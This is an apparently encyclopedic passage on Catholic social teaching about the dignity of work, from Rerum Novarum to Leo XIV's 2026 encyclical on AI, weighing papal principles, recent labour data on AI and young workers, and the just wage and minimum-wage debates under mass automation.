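# Catholic Social Teaching on the Dignity of Work and Policy for Mass Automation

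## Catholic social teaching and the prospect of mass automation

Catholic social teaching is the body of official Church teaching on economic and political life. By convention it begins with *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), a letter on the condition of industrial workers that Pope Leo XIII published on 15 May 1891. Its latest major text is *Magnifica Humanitas*, on artificial intelligence, which Pope Leo XIV signed exactly 135 years later and published on 25 May 2026. Between the two, popes wrote about wages, unions, property and the duties of the state, and repeatedly said that work is a good for the person who does it as well as a source of income.

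Mass automation, meaning automation that leaves a large share of adults without paid work that could support them, would challenge that claim. Governments would have to decide how people without wages get an income, whether to guarantee jobs, whether to restrict some uses of machines, and who should own the machines. Catholics disagree about all of this while citing the same texts, partly because the texts settle only some questions.

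### Who teaches, and what binds

The Vatican's official handbook, the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2006), describes Catholic social teaching as the work of the whole Church, including the laity, to which the pope and the bishops give official form. Popes and councils set the general direction, and bishops apply it to the circumstances of their own countries.

The most important documents in Catholic social teaching are encyclicals, papal letters of high teaching authority named after their opening words. Popes do not normally use them to define dogma infallibly, but the Vatican says that social teaching has the same authority as the Church's other moral teaching and that Catholics have a duty to adhere to it. How much assent a particular statement requires depends on the kind of teaching, how independent it is of changeable circumstances, and how often popes have repeated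 it. By all three criteria, the claim that a wage should support a worker's family requires much more assent than a pope's passing remark on one country's tax rates.

This is why principles bind Catholics while most policies are matters of prudential judgement, meaning judgement about how to apply a moral principle in particular circumstances. For example, the case for raising the minimum wage by a fifth needs a moral premise, that workers should earn enough to live on, and a factual one, that the increase will raise pay without destroying many jobs. Popes teach the moral premise, but the factual one belongs to economics, where bishops have no special competence. Two Catholics can therefore accept the same principle and vote differently. In the Compendium, the Vatican disclaims any attempt to organise society and assigns political and economic tasks to lay people. Leo XIV likewise said in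 *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026) that the Church has no technical answers to offer on AI and does not want to displace the experts.

Prudential judgement has limits. A Catholic can argue that a minimum wage backfires without rejecting Church teaching, but cannot claim that pay raises no moral question. Popes have also ruled out some policies, as Leo XIII did with the socialist proposal to abolish private property. The line between teaching and prudential judgement is harder to draw than the minimum wage example suggests, because encyclicals contain many fairly specific recommendations, and readers who dislike one have an incentive to classify it as prudential.

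Catholic social teaching is also meant for non-Catholics. *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII's 1963 encyclical on peace, was the first encyclical addressed to "all men of good will". The Church holds that its social principles rest on reason as well as revelation, so nonbelievers can judge the arguments on their merits.

### The main documents on work

Most of the encyclicals that deal with work mark an anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and each responds to some change in the economy.

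| Year | Document | Pope | Occasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1891 | *Rerum Novarum* | Leo XIII | Misery of industrial workers; conflict between labour and capital |
| 1931 | *Quadragesimo Anno* | Pius XI | Fortieth anniversary; the slump after 1929 |
| 1961 | *Mater et Magistra* | John XXIII | Seventieth anniversary; inequality between countries |
| 1981 | *Laborem Exercens* | John Paul II | Ninetieth anniversary; an encyclical wholly about work |
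| 1991 | *Centesimus Annus* | John Paul II | Hundredth anniversary; collapse of the Soviet system |
| 2009 | *Caritas in Veritate* | Benedict XVI | Four decades since Paul VI's encyclical on development; the financial crisis |
| 2015 | *Laudato Si'* | Francis | Environmental damage and its cost to the poor |
| 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Leo XIV | 135th anniversary; artificial intelligence |

The popes treat the principles as fixed and the applications as open to revision. Writing after a financial crash, Pius XI kept Leo XIII's defence of private property but added warnings about the power of financial groups. John Paul II wrote more warmly about the free economy in 1991 than his predecessors had, but insisted that it also needed solidarity. Leo XIV applies the principles to AI, which he compares with the industrial transformation of the nineteenth century. He thinks the consequences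 of AI may be greater.

### Five principles

Chapter four of the Vatican's *Compendium* lists four permanent principles: human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity and solidarity. Human dignity is the foundation of the other three. The universal destination of goods, which the Church derives from the common good, is important enough to questions of work and property to be listed with them.

Human dignity is the worth that every person has because God made human beings in his own image. Nobody earns it, and nobody loses it by becoming less productive. For example, a warehouse worker may pick fewer items an hour at sixty than she did at thirty. Her employer can consider her output when assigning tasks but must not set a pace that ruins her health, because she is a person and the pace is only a means. Leo XIV applies this principle to the digital economy, denying that anyone can be reduced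 to productivity, cognitive performance or data.

The common good is the set of social conditions that allow people to flourish, both as groups and as individuals. Suppose a port automates its cranes, and shippers and their customers gain more money than the dockers lose. Adding up the gains and losses would show an improvement, but a Catholic judging by the common good must also consider what happens to the dockers and their town, because a large gain to one group does not by itself make up for shutting another out of economic life.

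According to the universal destination of goods, God gave the earth and what it yields to everyone. Private property is legitimate as a way of putting those goods to use, and the same purpose limits it. John Paul II wrote in *Laborem Exercens* that the right to private property is "subordinated to the right to common use". The traditional example is a large estate that lies idle while farm workers nearby have no land. Paul VI accepted in *Populorum Progressio*, his 1967 encyclical on development, that the common good sometimes requires the state to expropriate such an estate. It is much less clear what the principle implies for an automated factory, because the factory is already in productive use. Its owner would still have obligations to people who have no share in what it produces.

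Solidarity is the duty of people and groups to take responsibility for one another's good. Pope Leo XIII called it "friendship", and Pius XI called it "social charity". Senior programmers would practise solidarity if they accepted a smaller pay rise so that their firm could keep hiring trainees, even though an AI system could do the trainees' work more cheaply.

Under subsidiarity, larger bodies should help smaller ones but not take over what the smaller ones can do themselves. If a company and its union can agree on a retraining plan, the labour ministry should leave them to it. But if every employer in a region is cutting staff at once, no company or union can cope alone, and the state has to help. Catholics disagree about when the principle supports government action and when it restrains it.

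### Three cases of automation

Arguments about work and AI often go wrong because the people arguing have different futures in mind. It helps to keep three cases apart.

In a hard transition, machines displace many workers, some of them for years, but new jobs that pay enough to live on eventually appear. Past technologies mostly followed this course. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that in earlier waves of innovation, people stayed employed at rising real wages because of their general ability to do other things. Policy in this case mainly has to support people until they find new work, through unemployment benefits, retraining and help with moving.

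A lasting shortage is a permanent lack of jobs that pay enough to live on. Plenty of work may still exist, but machines do much of it so cheaply that a large minority of adults can find only badly paid or irregular jobs, or none. Official unemployment could stay low, because statisticians do not count people as unemployed if they work a few badly paid hours or have given up looking for work. Retraining alone would not solve the problem, because there would be too few good jobs for the retrained workers.

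In the extreme case, most paid work would end because machines could do nearly everything employers now hire people to do, for less than a person needs to live on. Some jobs would remain where customers insist on a person, but most adults would need an income from ownership, the state or relatives. Papal teaching since 1891 has assumed that wages are the main way of distributing what the economy produces, and they could no longer play that role.

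The three could also follow one another, and their first years might look much the same. Firms would hire fewer people for the tasks that machines do well, and nobody could yet know whether other jobs would appear.

### Where things stand in late 2026

As of December 2026, AI models work as agents that carry out multi-step tasks autonomously, either individually or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of American workers use AI.

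Unemployment has not risen to match. Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that the American rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November. It fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than before.

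Economists disagree about what these numbers mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, calls the labour market "awesomely strong" and thinks employers are running out of people to hire. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that job growth has averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. One month's payroll figure is weak evidence for either view because it can be revised substantially. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), first put October's gain at 165,000, and its later revisions took 78,000 jobs off September and October combined. An unemployment rate of 4% rules out the end of most paid work. It is weaker evidence against a lasting shortage of jobs, because people who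 stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed, although low immigration would also shrink the labour force.

The more specific evidence concerns young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over the tasks involved. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young people's employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than in the less exposed group (89 versus 110 workers for every 100 at the start). This is the paper's headline figure, up from 15% a year earlier.

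Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, with little sign of more dismissals. Base pay has hardly changed. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers.

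Whether AI caused this is still disputed. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, call the diagnosis flawed. The Stanford economists have some good replies: the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They present the result as a description rather than a causal estimate. The gap is probably real but smaller than 19% in the whole economy, and how much of it AI caused is unknown.

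Evidence from elsewhere points in a similar direction. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in both the United States and Britain. Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms from early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that it is too early to determine the total effect, because firms' adoption remains modest and the record is short, but they allow that certain trends could be linked to the emergence of AI.

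So far, the data best fit the early stage of a hard but narrow transition that mainly affects people entering certain office occupations. They do not yet show mass automation. A lasting shortage of jobs remains possible, since it could also begin with firms hiring fewer beginners. It would become the more likely explanation if the gap spread to experienced workers, if pay in exposed jobs began to fall, or if the people who missed a first job in 2025 still had not found steady work by age thirty.

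## What the popes say work is for

Popes since Leo XIII have held that work benefits the person who does it in ways beyond the wage. A government that replaces the wage of someone who lost a job to a machine might therefore not fully compensate them. The popes are less clear about what these other benefits are, and about whether only a paid job can provide them.

### Labour as personal and necessary

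The teaching began as an argument about pay. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII rejected the idea that a wage is fair because the worker agreed to it. Labour, he wrote in paragraph 44, is both personal and necessary. It is personal because the strength a worker puts into a job is part of him and belongs to nobody else. It is necessary because he cannot live without his wages, and he has a duty to stay alive. If labour were only personal, he would be free to accept any wage or none. But he must earn in order to eat, so his consent does not make a wage just.

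Leo XIII gave a narrower account of work than later popes did. He defined labour as exertion to obtain what life requires, and he wrote in paragraph 5 that people take paid work to acquire property. Someone who regards a job purely as a source of income could agree with all of that. His argument also relied on the fact that poor people in the economy of his day could get a living only by earning it. If a country paid every adult enough to live on from the profits of automated industry, labour would no longer be necessary in Leo's sense. Only its personal character would remain, and by his own analysis that leaves people free not to work.

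In paragraph 17, Leo XIII made a different argument. Even if human beings had never sinned, he wrote, they would still have worked, but by choice and with delight. Sin made bodily labour compulsory and painful. An economy in which machines did all the necessary work might therefore look like a partial return to Eden, but Leo would have distrusted the comparison. In the next paragraph he wrote that people who promise the poor undisturbed rest and constant enjoyment are deluding them.

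### The person who works

John Paul II had worked in a quarry and a chemical plant during the German occupation of Poland, and he made the worker's own good the centre of the teaching. *Laborem Exercens* (John Paul II, 1981) begins by defining work very broadly, as "any activity by man, whether manual or intellectual, whatever its nature or circumstances". It adds that the activity must be recognisable as work, which makes the definition somewhat circular, but it does not mention pay. The list in section 9 of people who know toil includes miners, scientists, nurses, and women who run homes and bring up children, often without recognition from society or even from their families.

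John Paul II took his framework from the command in Genesis to "subdue the earth". He read it to mean that work starts in a person and changes something outside that person. Work therefore has an objective dimension (the product, tools and techniques) and a subjective dimension (the person working and what the work does to him or her). In a bakery, the objective dimension includes the loaves and the oven. The subjective dimension includes the baker's judgement about the dough, her patience, and her knowledge that she is feeding her neighbours. A machine that made identical loaves would replace everything in the objective dimension, but someone who counted only loaves would miss the loss of the baker's part in the work.

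In section 6 John Paul II argued that the subjective dimension matters more. A person can plan, make decisions about his own life and seek fulfilment, and his work should help him become more fully a person. The moral value of work therefore comes mainly from its being done by a person, and only secondarily from the kind of work it is. Ancient societies left manual labour to slaves because they thought it unworthy of free men. John Paul II contrasted this view with the example of Jesus, who spent most of his life working as a carpenter. We can still rate a surgeon's output above a street sweeper's, but that does not give the surgeon higher standing as a worker.

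John Paul II concluded that work is "for man" and not man "for work". This principle counts against employers who discard staff like worn-out equipment. It also seems to count against preserving every job, because if work exists for people, a task that only wears them out should not be kept merely because it is work.

John Paul II thought work was good despite the toil it involves. He called it an arduous good, a term from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, and wrote that it expresses and increases human dignity. Through work, he wrote, a person becomes "more a human being". He acknowledged counterexamples such as forced labour in concentration camps, so he must have meant work under decent conditions. He also valued work because it gives people the means to found a family and adds to what a nation hands on to later generations.

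### Machines in *Laborem Exercens*

In section 5 of *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II called technology an ally of work because it makes work easier and faster and often improves the product. He also said it can become almost an enemy, when it takes the satisfaction, creativity and responsibility out of a job, puts many people out of their previous employment, or turns people into servants of the machine. Unemployment is only one of these harms. An insurance clerk who used to assess claims, and now approves an AI system's assessments at one a minute, still has her job and salary but has lost much of what John Paul II thought work was for.

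In section 1 of *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II listed automation first among the changes that experts expected to affect work as much as the industrial revolution had. He thought these changes might bring millions of skilled workers unemployment, "at least for a time", or a need for retraining. This is the hard transition, in which new jobs eventually appear, and he did not consider a lasting shortage of work. In section 8 he described the "unemployment of intellectuals", which occurs when more people get degrees while demand for educated labour falls. He blamed this partly on badly directed education and did not mention machines. Even so, the recent fall in hiring of young Americans for office jobs exposed to AI looks more like the unemployment he described there than like the effects of factory automation in 1981.

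In section 12 of *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II gives labour priority over capital on both causal and moral grounds. He argues that labour is the primary cause of what the economy produces and capital is only its instrument, because people made every tool from the first plough to the computer. He also argues that workers rank higher than capital because they are persons and capital is a collection of things.

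Mass automation would make the claim about causes harder to defend, because living workers would contribute very little to the product of a factory that ran for months without staff. John Paul II offered a possible reply in section 13, where he wrote that everyone who works inherits what earlier people developed. On this view, the empty factory is stored-up human work. The description also fits AI models fairly well, since developers train them on what millions of people have written. But it gives someone who is out of work today no part in production, only a possible claim on the proceeds. The moral claim does not depend on who produces what, so it would hold even if most paid work ended. It requires that machines serve people, but whether it also requires that people have jobs is a separate question.

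### What Leo XIV keeps and adds

Leo XIV adopts most of this account in *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraph 148 he repeats John Paul II's claim that work is the "essential key" to the social question, and says that human work in some way continues God's. He adds the example of Benedict of Nursia, the sixth-century monk who joined prayer to daily labour. In paragraph 149 he calls work "a requirement of the human condition" and a normal path to maturity and fulfilment. He infers from this that financial aid cannot be the only response to poverty. The word "normal" leaves room for infants and people with very severe disabilities, who do not take this path, and nothing in Leo's account of dignity allows anyone to rank them lower for it.

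Leo XIV's main addition on working conditions is in paragraph 150. Quoting an earlier text, he writes that AI frequently makes workers adapt to the speed of machines, when designers should have fitted the machines to the workers. It can also erode workers' skills through disuse, subject them to automated surveillance, and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. He gives no figures to support "frequently", and the American payroll data on young workers cannot test the claim because they record employment and pay but not working conditions.

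In paragraph 151 he follows John Paul II in calling unemployment a grave evil and, on a massive scale, a social calamity for which the state has particular responsibility. He adds that firms often innovate solely to cut costs, and that people in some places have good reason to fear a large, rapid loss of jobs. He says many sectors already combine very high pay for a few specialists with falling wages for much of the workforce. His claim about wages goes further than the American payroll evidence on AI, in which base pay had hardly changed by June 2026.

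Paragraph 154 comes closest to addressing mass automation. Leo XIV describes a technologically advanced society that guarantees employment to only a small fraction of its people. The others risk "forced inactivity", without responsibility or daily tasks. Such a society would grow richer while its members developed less as human beings, which he thinks would undermine social peace. He concludes that access to work for all must be a high priority of public policy and a test of any model of development.

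He adds that wherever work is shrinking or changing radically because of processes outside democratic control, societies must rethink what work is and how it relates to citizenship, so that people without jobs can still take part in society. The relation is partly legal. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, and in many countries a pension depends on a record of paid work. Unions, which give workers a collective voice, mostly organise people who have jobs. A lasting shortage of jobs would weaken all three. Leo XIV does not say which of them a government should separate from employment.

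### Buenos Aires, November 2026

Leo XIV returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina, speaking to workers, employers, trade unionists and members of popular movements. He visited while President Javier Milei's government was cutting public spending as part of sweeping economic reforms, according to Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity* (2026).

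In a speech published by the Vatican in Italian as *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina*, Leo XIV (2026) quoted John Paul II's statement that people share in the Creator's work through their own, and said it remains true however much the structure of work changes. He said that people should put their whole potential into every job, and that the job should help them develop fully. Where a few people dominate the economy, he said, workers count only for their efficiency. His general rule, as Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo* gives it in English, is that the economy "must be at the service of the person". He acknowledged that this might sound theoretical.

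His remarks on automation were more concrete. According to the Vatican News account in El Pregonero's *León XIV* (2026), he warned that AI and deregulated automation could put many jobs at risk, and he asked for stable policies that favour full employment. He said that access to work for all must remain a priority of public policy, a line Lejtman (2026) quoted in the headline of *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA*. He also said that depriving people of work not only denies them an income but also gravely wounds their dignity and plunges them into social exclusion.

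In the same speech he praised the work of people few of whom have formal jobs. El Pregonero mentions unpaid housework and the people who look after children without pay in the poorest neighbourhoods. He also commended Argentina's *cartoneros*, who collect cardboard and other waste for recycling, for organising themselves instead of waiting for help from the state.

### Unearned dignity and the loss of work

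The remark about wounded dignity seems to contradict the encyclical. In paragraphs 51 to 53, Leo XIV writes that nobody earns human dignity and that no failure or exclusion can reduce it. He describes as particularly insidious the idea that people must justify their worth and that more efficient people are worth more. If dignity cannot be reduced, it is hard to see how unemployment could wound it.

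He answers this in paragraph 52 by distinguishing four meanings of "dignity". Ontological dignity is the worth people have simply because they exist and God loves them. Moral dignity depends on how they choose and act, social dignity on their living conditions and the respect others show them, and existential dignity on how they see their own worth. Only ontological dignity is fixed. For example, a fifty-year-old translator whose agency replaces her with software, and who cannot find other work, has the same ontological dignity as before. Her social dignity falls if she loses her flat, or if officials treat her as a cheat when she claims benefits. Her existential dignity falls if she comes to believe that she is no use to anyone.

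On this view, work expresses dignity but does not confer it, much as speech expresses thought. A government that silences a critic leaves his thoughts intact, but it wrongs him because he has thoughts to express. Similarly, the translator's fixed worth is a reason to care that she has lost her work. This removes the contradiction, though it requires reading John Paul II charitably, because he wrote that work "increases" dignity without saying which kind, and he cannot have meant the ontological kind.

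This answer makes paid jobs in particular harder to defend, because social and existential dignity depend partly on how a society treats people without jobs. If the translator had enough to live on, and her neighbours and the benefits office respected her as before, she would regain much of that dignity. The rest of the case would have to rely on what work does for her regardless of what others think, such as making her use her judgement and answer for the results, and she might get that from teaching refugees the language without pay.

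### Jobs or activity

The popes attribute several benefits to work, and these do not all have the same requirements.

| Benefit | Where the popes describe it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A living for the worker and family | Leo XIII, 44; John Paul II, 10 | An income, from wages or elsewhere |
| Personal growth and responsibility | John Paul II, 6 and 9; Leo XIV, 149 | Demanding activity, paid or unpaid |
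| Relationships and daily tasks | Leo XIV, 154 | Regular activity with other people |
| A contribution to the community | Leo XIV, 148 and 154 | Activity that somebody else needs |
| A recognised place in society | Leo XIV, 154 | Whatever law and custom reward, at present mostly a job |

None of these benefits requires a paid job, although a job often provides all of them together. By John Paul II's definition of work, a society could lose most of its jobs and still have plenty of work. Yet when the popes turn to policy, they talk about employment. In paragraph 152 Leo XIV writes that protecting employment opportunities must remain the general rule, and in paragraph 154 he moves from a lack of employment to "forced inactivity" in a single sentence. But a father at home caring for three small children is active without being employed. Leo's step assumes that most people without jobs would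 not find other demanding things to do. He says only that they "risk" inactivity, so he may intend a prediction, which psychologists and economists can test.

A Catholic who thinks the teaching defends jobs as such has some good arguments, but they are all reasons for preferring jobs under present institutions. People who do unpaid work usually depend on a spouse or a benefits office for money. A wage also shows that somebody valued the work enough to pay for it. And a job obliges people to turn up on bad mornings, when they might easily drop a voluntary commitment. A government could change at least the financial dependence.

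The popes are best read as defending contribution, meaning activity that other people need, and as treating a job as the usual way to contribute. This explains why Leo XIV could call for full employment and praise unpaid childminders in the same speech, and why he would not think it enough to give people a comfortable income for doing nothing.

On this reading, mass automation threatens people's opportunities to contribute to others, which neither money nor hobbies can replace. If machines could do nearly everything that strangers want from one another, people would still need their own parents, children and friends. A widow who wants her son to visit would not accept a robot in his place. But opportunities to contribute would depend heavily on personal ties, and people with few such ties would have little to offer anyone. Neither John Paul II nor Leo XIV discusses this problem.

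### Old categories and new conditions

In paragraph 17 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that AI challenges the categories of Catholic social teaching from within and calls for their development. By that standard, his treatment of work is conservative. He takes the "essential key" and his account of unemployment from the teaching of 1981, and his support for unions and mutual associations from that of 1891. He does not develop a theology of labour for people who may never have an employer.

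He asks societies to rethink the link between work and citizenship but does not begin to do so himself. He gives no criterion for deciding which unpaid activities a society should recognise as work. If a woman lives on a dividend from automated industry and spends her days caring for elderly neighbours, it is unclear whether she has fully met the "requirement of the human condition" or has found a second-best substitute for a career. He also does not adapt the priority of labour to production that uses hardly any labour.

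Nobody yet lives in an economy without jobs, and with American unemployment at 4%, a pope who rewrote the doctrine for one might be addressing a problem that never arises. That is a fair reason not to propose new institutions, but a weaker one for leaving the principles undeveloped, since Leo XIV himself raises the possibility of such an economy and concedes in paragraph 155 that the older instruments, including unions and cooperatives, are no longer sufficient by themselves.

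A better defence is that the old categories were always broader than "employment". For John Paul II, the subject of work is a person, employed or not, and his definition already covers the woman who cares for her neighbours. In paragraph 47 Leo XIV also asks universities and theologians to develop the principles for the digital age, so he does not present his treatment as complete. The criticism therefore applies more to his use of the doctrine than to its foundations. He could, for example, have said that raising children is work in the full sense and asked what follows for pension rights.

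### Leisure and worship

Other Christian thinkers believe that the popes have made work too important. The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper argued in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture*, published in German in 1948, that modern societies were becoming a world of "total work", in which activities count only if they are useful and people count only for their function. By leisure he meant a receptive state of mind in which someone contemplates the world without wanting to use it, rather than idleness or a break that restores people for more work. He thought its deepest source was worship, because a feast day withdraws time from use just as a temple withdraws land. Pieper pointed out that medieval theologians understood sloth as a refusal to be what God wants one to be, so even someone who never stops working can be slothful in that sense.

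Pieper and John Paul II both relied on Aquinas. John Paul II took from him the idea of an arduous good, while Pieper quoted his remark that virtue lies in the good more than in the difficult, to counter the modern suspicion that anything effortless must be worthless. If Pieper was right, machines that removed toil would remove nothing essential. But he also gave enthusiasts for a jobless future reason for caution. He thought that people whose lives had consisted entirely of work would be incapable of leisure, and he doubted that real leisure could survive apart from worship, a condition that a largely secular country would find hard to meet.

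Some Protestant theologians have gone further. Karl Barth, in the part of his *Church Dogmatics* published in 1951, treated work as necessary but secondary to the service of God, and noted that Jesus called his disciples away from their trades. Stanley Hauerwas replied to *Laborem Exercens* in a 1983 essay, *Work as Co-Creation*, whose subtitle calls the idea "remarkably bad". He argued that God has finished creating and does not need human beings to complete the job. Jonathan Malesic, a former theology professor, argued in *The End of Burnout* (2022) that societies should stop treating a job as proof of dignity, because people have dignity before they do any work. He shares this premise with Leo XIV but gives work a much smaller place in a good life.

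The popes have answers to some of these objections. Leo XIII wrote in paragraph 40 that life on earth is not the final purpose of human beings, and in paragraph 41 he defended Sunday rest as time for worship. John Paul II wrote that people should imitate God in resting as well as in working. When he called work the key to the social question, he was writing about how to organise a society rather than about salvation. He drew a lesson about work from Jesus's years as a carpenter, while Barth drew the opposite lesson from Jesus's call to leave such work behind. The Gospels contain almost nothing about the carpentry, so neither lesson carries much weight. Hauerwas's objection is harder to answer, because the passage that Leo XIV quoted in Buenos Aires does say that human beings complete creation, if only "in a certain sense".

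Leo XIV and Pieper could agree that "forced inactivity" is not leisure, but their emphases would lead to different uses of the time that machines save. Governments should look for new jobs to replace the old ones if work is the normal path to fulfilment, but shorten everyone's hours if work is for the sake of leisure. A three-day week would partly satisfy both views, because most people would still contribute through a job and have time for other things. It would suit a lasting shortage of jobs better than the end of most paid work, when there would be too little work left to share.

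## The just wage when machines are cheaper

If most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages, those wages have to be high enough to live on. Popes since Leo XIII have therefore taught that employers owe a just wage, a moral minimum that applies whatever pay the worker and employer agreed on. They had in mind employers who could pay more and chose not to. Cheap machines raise a different problem, because an employer who pays the just wage may lose customers to a competitor who employs nobody.

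### Why agreement is not enough

In paragraph 45 of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII argued that natural justice requires a wage sufficient to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", because people who must earn in order to eat are in no position to refuse a lower one. He held that a worker who accepts less out of necessity, or for fear of something worse, is a victim of force and injustice. He was rejecting the view, described in paragraph 43, that free consent settles the wage and the state should step in only if the employer withholds the agreed sum or the worker leaves the job unfinished.

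In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII was cautious about enforcing a just wage. Because trades and places differ so much, he preferred boards or workers' associations to set standards, with the state backing them if necessary. He was also vague about how much the just wage should be. Paragraph 45 mentions only the wage-earner's own support. The family appears in the next paragraph, where he observed that a man who could keep a wife and children in comfort would also be able to save. Catholics could therefore disagree about whether the minimum itself had to cover a family.

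### Three tests of a just wage

Pius XI (1931) settled that question in *Quadragesimo Anno* and set three tests for a just wage. It must support the worker and his family, take account of the condition of the firm, and serve the common good.

In paragraph 71 of *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI wrote that a father's pay should meet his family's ordinary needs. He called it an intolerable abuse when a father's low wage forced a mother to work outside the home. Where existing conditions made such a wage impossible, he held that social justice required changing them as soon as possible.

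Pius XI wrote in paragraph 72 that it would be unjust to demand wages that ruin a business and so harm its workers. But an employer may not cut pay because he lacks initiative or has been indifferent to "technical and economic progress". If an employer today refused to buy machines and fell behind his rivals, he could not easily use the condition of his firm as an excuse for reducing wages, even if he had refused out of loyalty to his staff. Pius XI also blamed outsiders who force a business to sell its product for less than a just price, as a supermarket chain might do to a small supplier.

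In paragraph 74 of *Quadragesimo Anno*, the common good mainly means employment. Pius XI was writing during a slump, and he thought wages that were either too high or too low could cause unemployment. He wanted them set so that as many people as possible could find work and make a living from it. The concern that high wages reduce employment has therefore been part of Catholic teaching since 1931.

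When a machine is cheaper than a person, the tests for a just wage can conflict. The wage a family needs may be too high to keep the firm in business or to preserve jobs. Pius XI considered this only as an extreme crisis in a particular business. In paragraph 73 of *Quadragesimo Anno*, he wrote that people must then consider whether the business can continue or whether the workers should be "cared for in some other way". He did not say how, or at whose expense.

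### Ryan's living wage

The American priest John A. Ryan (1906) had already tried to work out in *A Living Wage* who owes the wage and why. He began with everyone's right to get a decent living from the earth's resources on reasonable terms. For a labourer, this becomes a right to a wage because, in the existing economic order, he has no other reasonable way to get a living. The duty to pay falls on the employer because he owns and sells the product, and so receives the money. Ryan called him a "social paymaster", who hands out what the community owes to its workers.

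A reviewer in The Spectator (1906) thought most people took a living wage to mean a fair exchange, "a fair day's wage for a fair day's work", whereas Ryan based it on need. Ryan pointed out that nobody can measure how much of a cotton factory's output is due to the bookkeeper and how much to the spinner, since the factory needs both. And when the price of cloth rises, a spinner may earn more for the same effort. Ryan considered productivity the weakest claim to a share in a joint product, weaker than effort and much weaker than need.

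He defined inability to pay strictly. An employer may keep enough for his own family to live decently, but he must pay a living wage before he buys luxuries, expands the business or takes interest on the capital he has invested in it. An employer who still cannot pay is released from this duty for the time being, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible. The duty then passes to other, better-off members of society, according to Hammond's reading in *Strange Bedfellows* (2010).

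Ryan is unusually explicit about the conditions of his argument. If people could get a decent living in some other way, they would keep their right to a livelihood, but it would no longer be a right to a wage.

### Minimum wages and jobs

Ryan campaigned for legal minimum wages and helped to draft Minnesota's law. Most economists of the previous century had been sceptical of such laws because an employer loses money on a worker whose labour brings in less than it costs. If the law sets pay at 15 an hour and the labour brings in 12, the employer loses 3 an hour and will eventually cut the job.

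H. B. Lees Smith of the London School of Economics, whom Hammond quotes, warned in 1907 that a minimum wage might create a class of people whom the state had barred from employment. He thought that anyone proposing such a law should say what would happen to them. The Harvard economist Frank Taussig wanted to confine part of this class and prevent them from having children. Sidney Webb, a leading supporter of minimum wages, also favoured eugenic measures. Hammond argues that Ryan avoided such proposals because he believed that every person is sacred, however little they can produce. That belief would matter to many more people under mass automation, because even the work of healthy and competent adults could be worth less than the minimum wage.

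Ryan replied to the economists that part of the higher pay would come out of profits and interest. Badly run firms would close, and better ones would take over their trade and workers. People who ate properly would produce more. He also expected higher wages to push employers to buy better machinery. In 1906 he could count this as an advantage, since machines made workers productive enough to earn the higher wage. But if machines replace workers, the same pressure defeats the purpose of the law.

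Modern research gives Ryan considerable support when minimum-wage increases are moderate. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with those across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not, and found no loss of jobs. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, studied 138 increases in American states between 1979 and 2016. In the five years after an increase, jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared, but about as many appeared at or just above it. The usual explanation is that many employers pay people less than they are worth to the firm, because changing jobs is difficult. The law can then raise pay without making the worker unprofitable. Ryan had made a similar point about workers who cannot afford to hold out for a better offer.

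Other economists are less reassured. Neumark and Shirley (2022), in *Myth or Measurement*, reviewed the American studies and found that about 79% of the estimated effects on employment were negative. The effect of California's $20 hourly minimum for large fast-food chains, which began in April 2024, is also disputed. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimated that it eliminated about 18,000 jobs, roughly 3% of the sector's total, while Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy at Berkeley found no significant loss. The evidence does not seem to settle the dispute, but moderate minimum wages probably eliminate few jobs, and high ones are less well studied. None of the minimum wages that Cengiz and colleagues examined was above 59% of the median wage.

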